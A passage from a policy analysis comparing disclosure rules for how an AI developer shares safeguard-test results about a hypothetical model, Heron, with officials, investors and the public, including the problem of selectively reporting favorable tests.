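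A log could discourage honesty if the developer rarely met officials about alignment, since investors would read any meeting as bad news. Monthly meetings would solve this problem because each entry would be routine.

Even with no restriction, the developer tells officials about the failure only if they seem likely to help. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that, after what happened to Anthropic's Fable, AI companies felt they had to keep the government happy even though the president's order was voluntary. If officials seemed likely to block Heron, none of the five rules would make the developer volunteer the failure. That would require a duty to run the test and report the result.

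#### Only investors see a favorable result

An outside team attacks Heron's safeguards for two weeks and fails to break them. The developer shows the result only to three investment funds, without mentioning that four other teams broke the safeguards.

| Rule | What officials learn | What the public learns | Does the developer gain from a costly signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing | Nothing | No, because the investors are already persuaded |
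| Ban | The result, if the developer publishes it | The same | Yes, if its safeguards are sound |
| Simultaneous publication | The result, the same day | The same | Yes, if its safeguards are sound |
| Delayed publication | The result, after the funds have invested | The same | Little |
| Public log | That investors heard about safety | The same | Sometimes, if outsiders ask for proof |

Simultaneous publication works best here because the result contains no dangerous details and the developer wants investors to hear it. Once the claim is public, skeptics can challenge it. A developer with sound safeguards could then gain by inviting new attackers, or by promising to withdraw Heron if they succeed, while a developer that had been lucky would take a serious risk by doing either. In this case, four teams have already broken the safeguards, so the developer would probably cancel the briefing.

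But publishing only what the funds saw would mislead the public in the same way. If each of five teams had a 30% chance of missing the flaws in a badly protected model, the chance that at least one would miss them would be 83%. The rule should therefore require the developer to publish the results of all similar tests whenever it uses one to attract money.

A log of private briefings would help less, but it would make a developer's public silence harder to excuse. Outsiders would learn that a result exists from an entry such as "safeguard test results, three investors, May 4." Officials could keep a similar log of their own meetings with developers.

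#### A different rule for each recipient

A government could set different rules for different briefings. It could let developers brief officials and security teams in confidence, but log those briefings and require a redacted report later. Developers would have to publish any safety result the same day they used it to attract investors or customers.

The rule would be weakest where a company both invests in a developer and exchanges safety information with it. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, competes with it and exchanges safety information with it through the Frontier Model Forum. A developer could give a flattering test result to such a company's security team and hope that it reached the investment team. The Forum's limits on how members use information would forbid this, but an examiner would need records from both companies to prove that it had happened.
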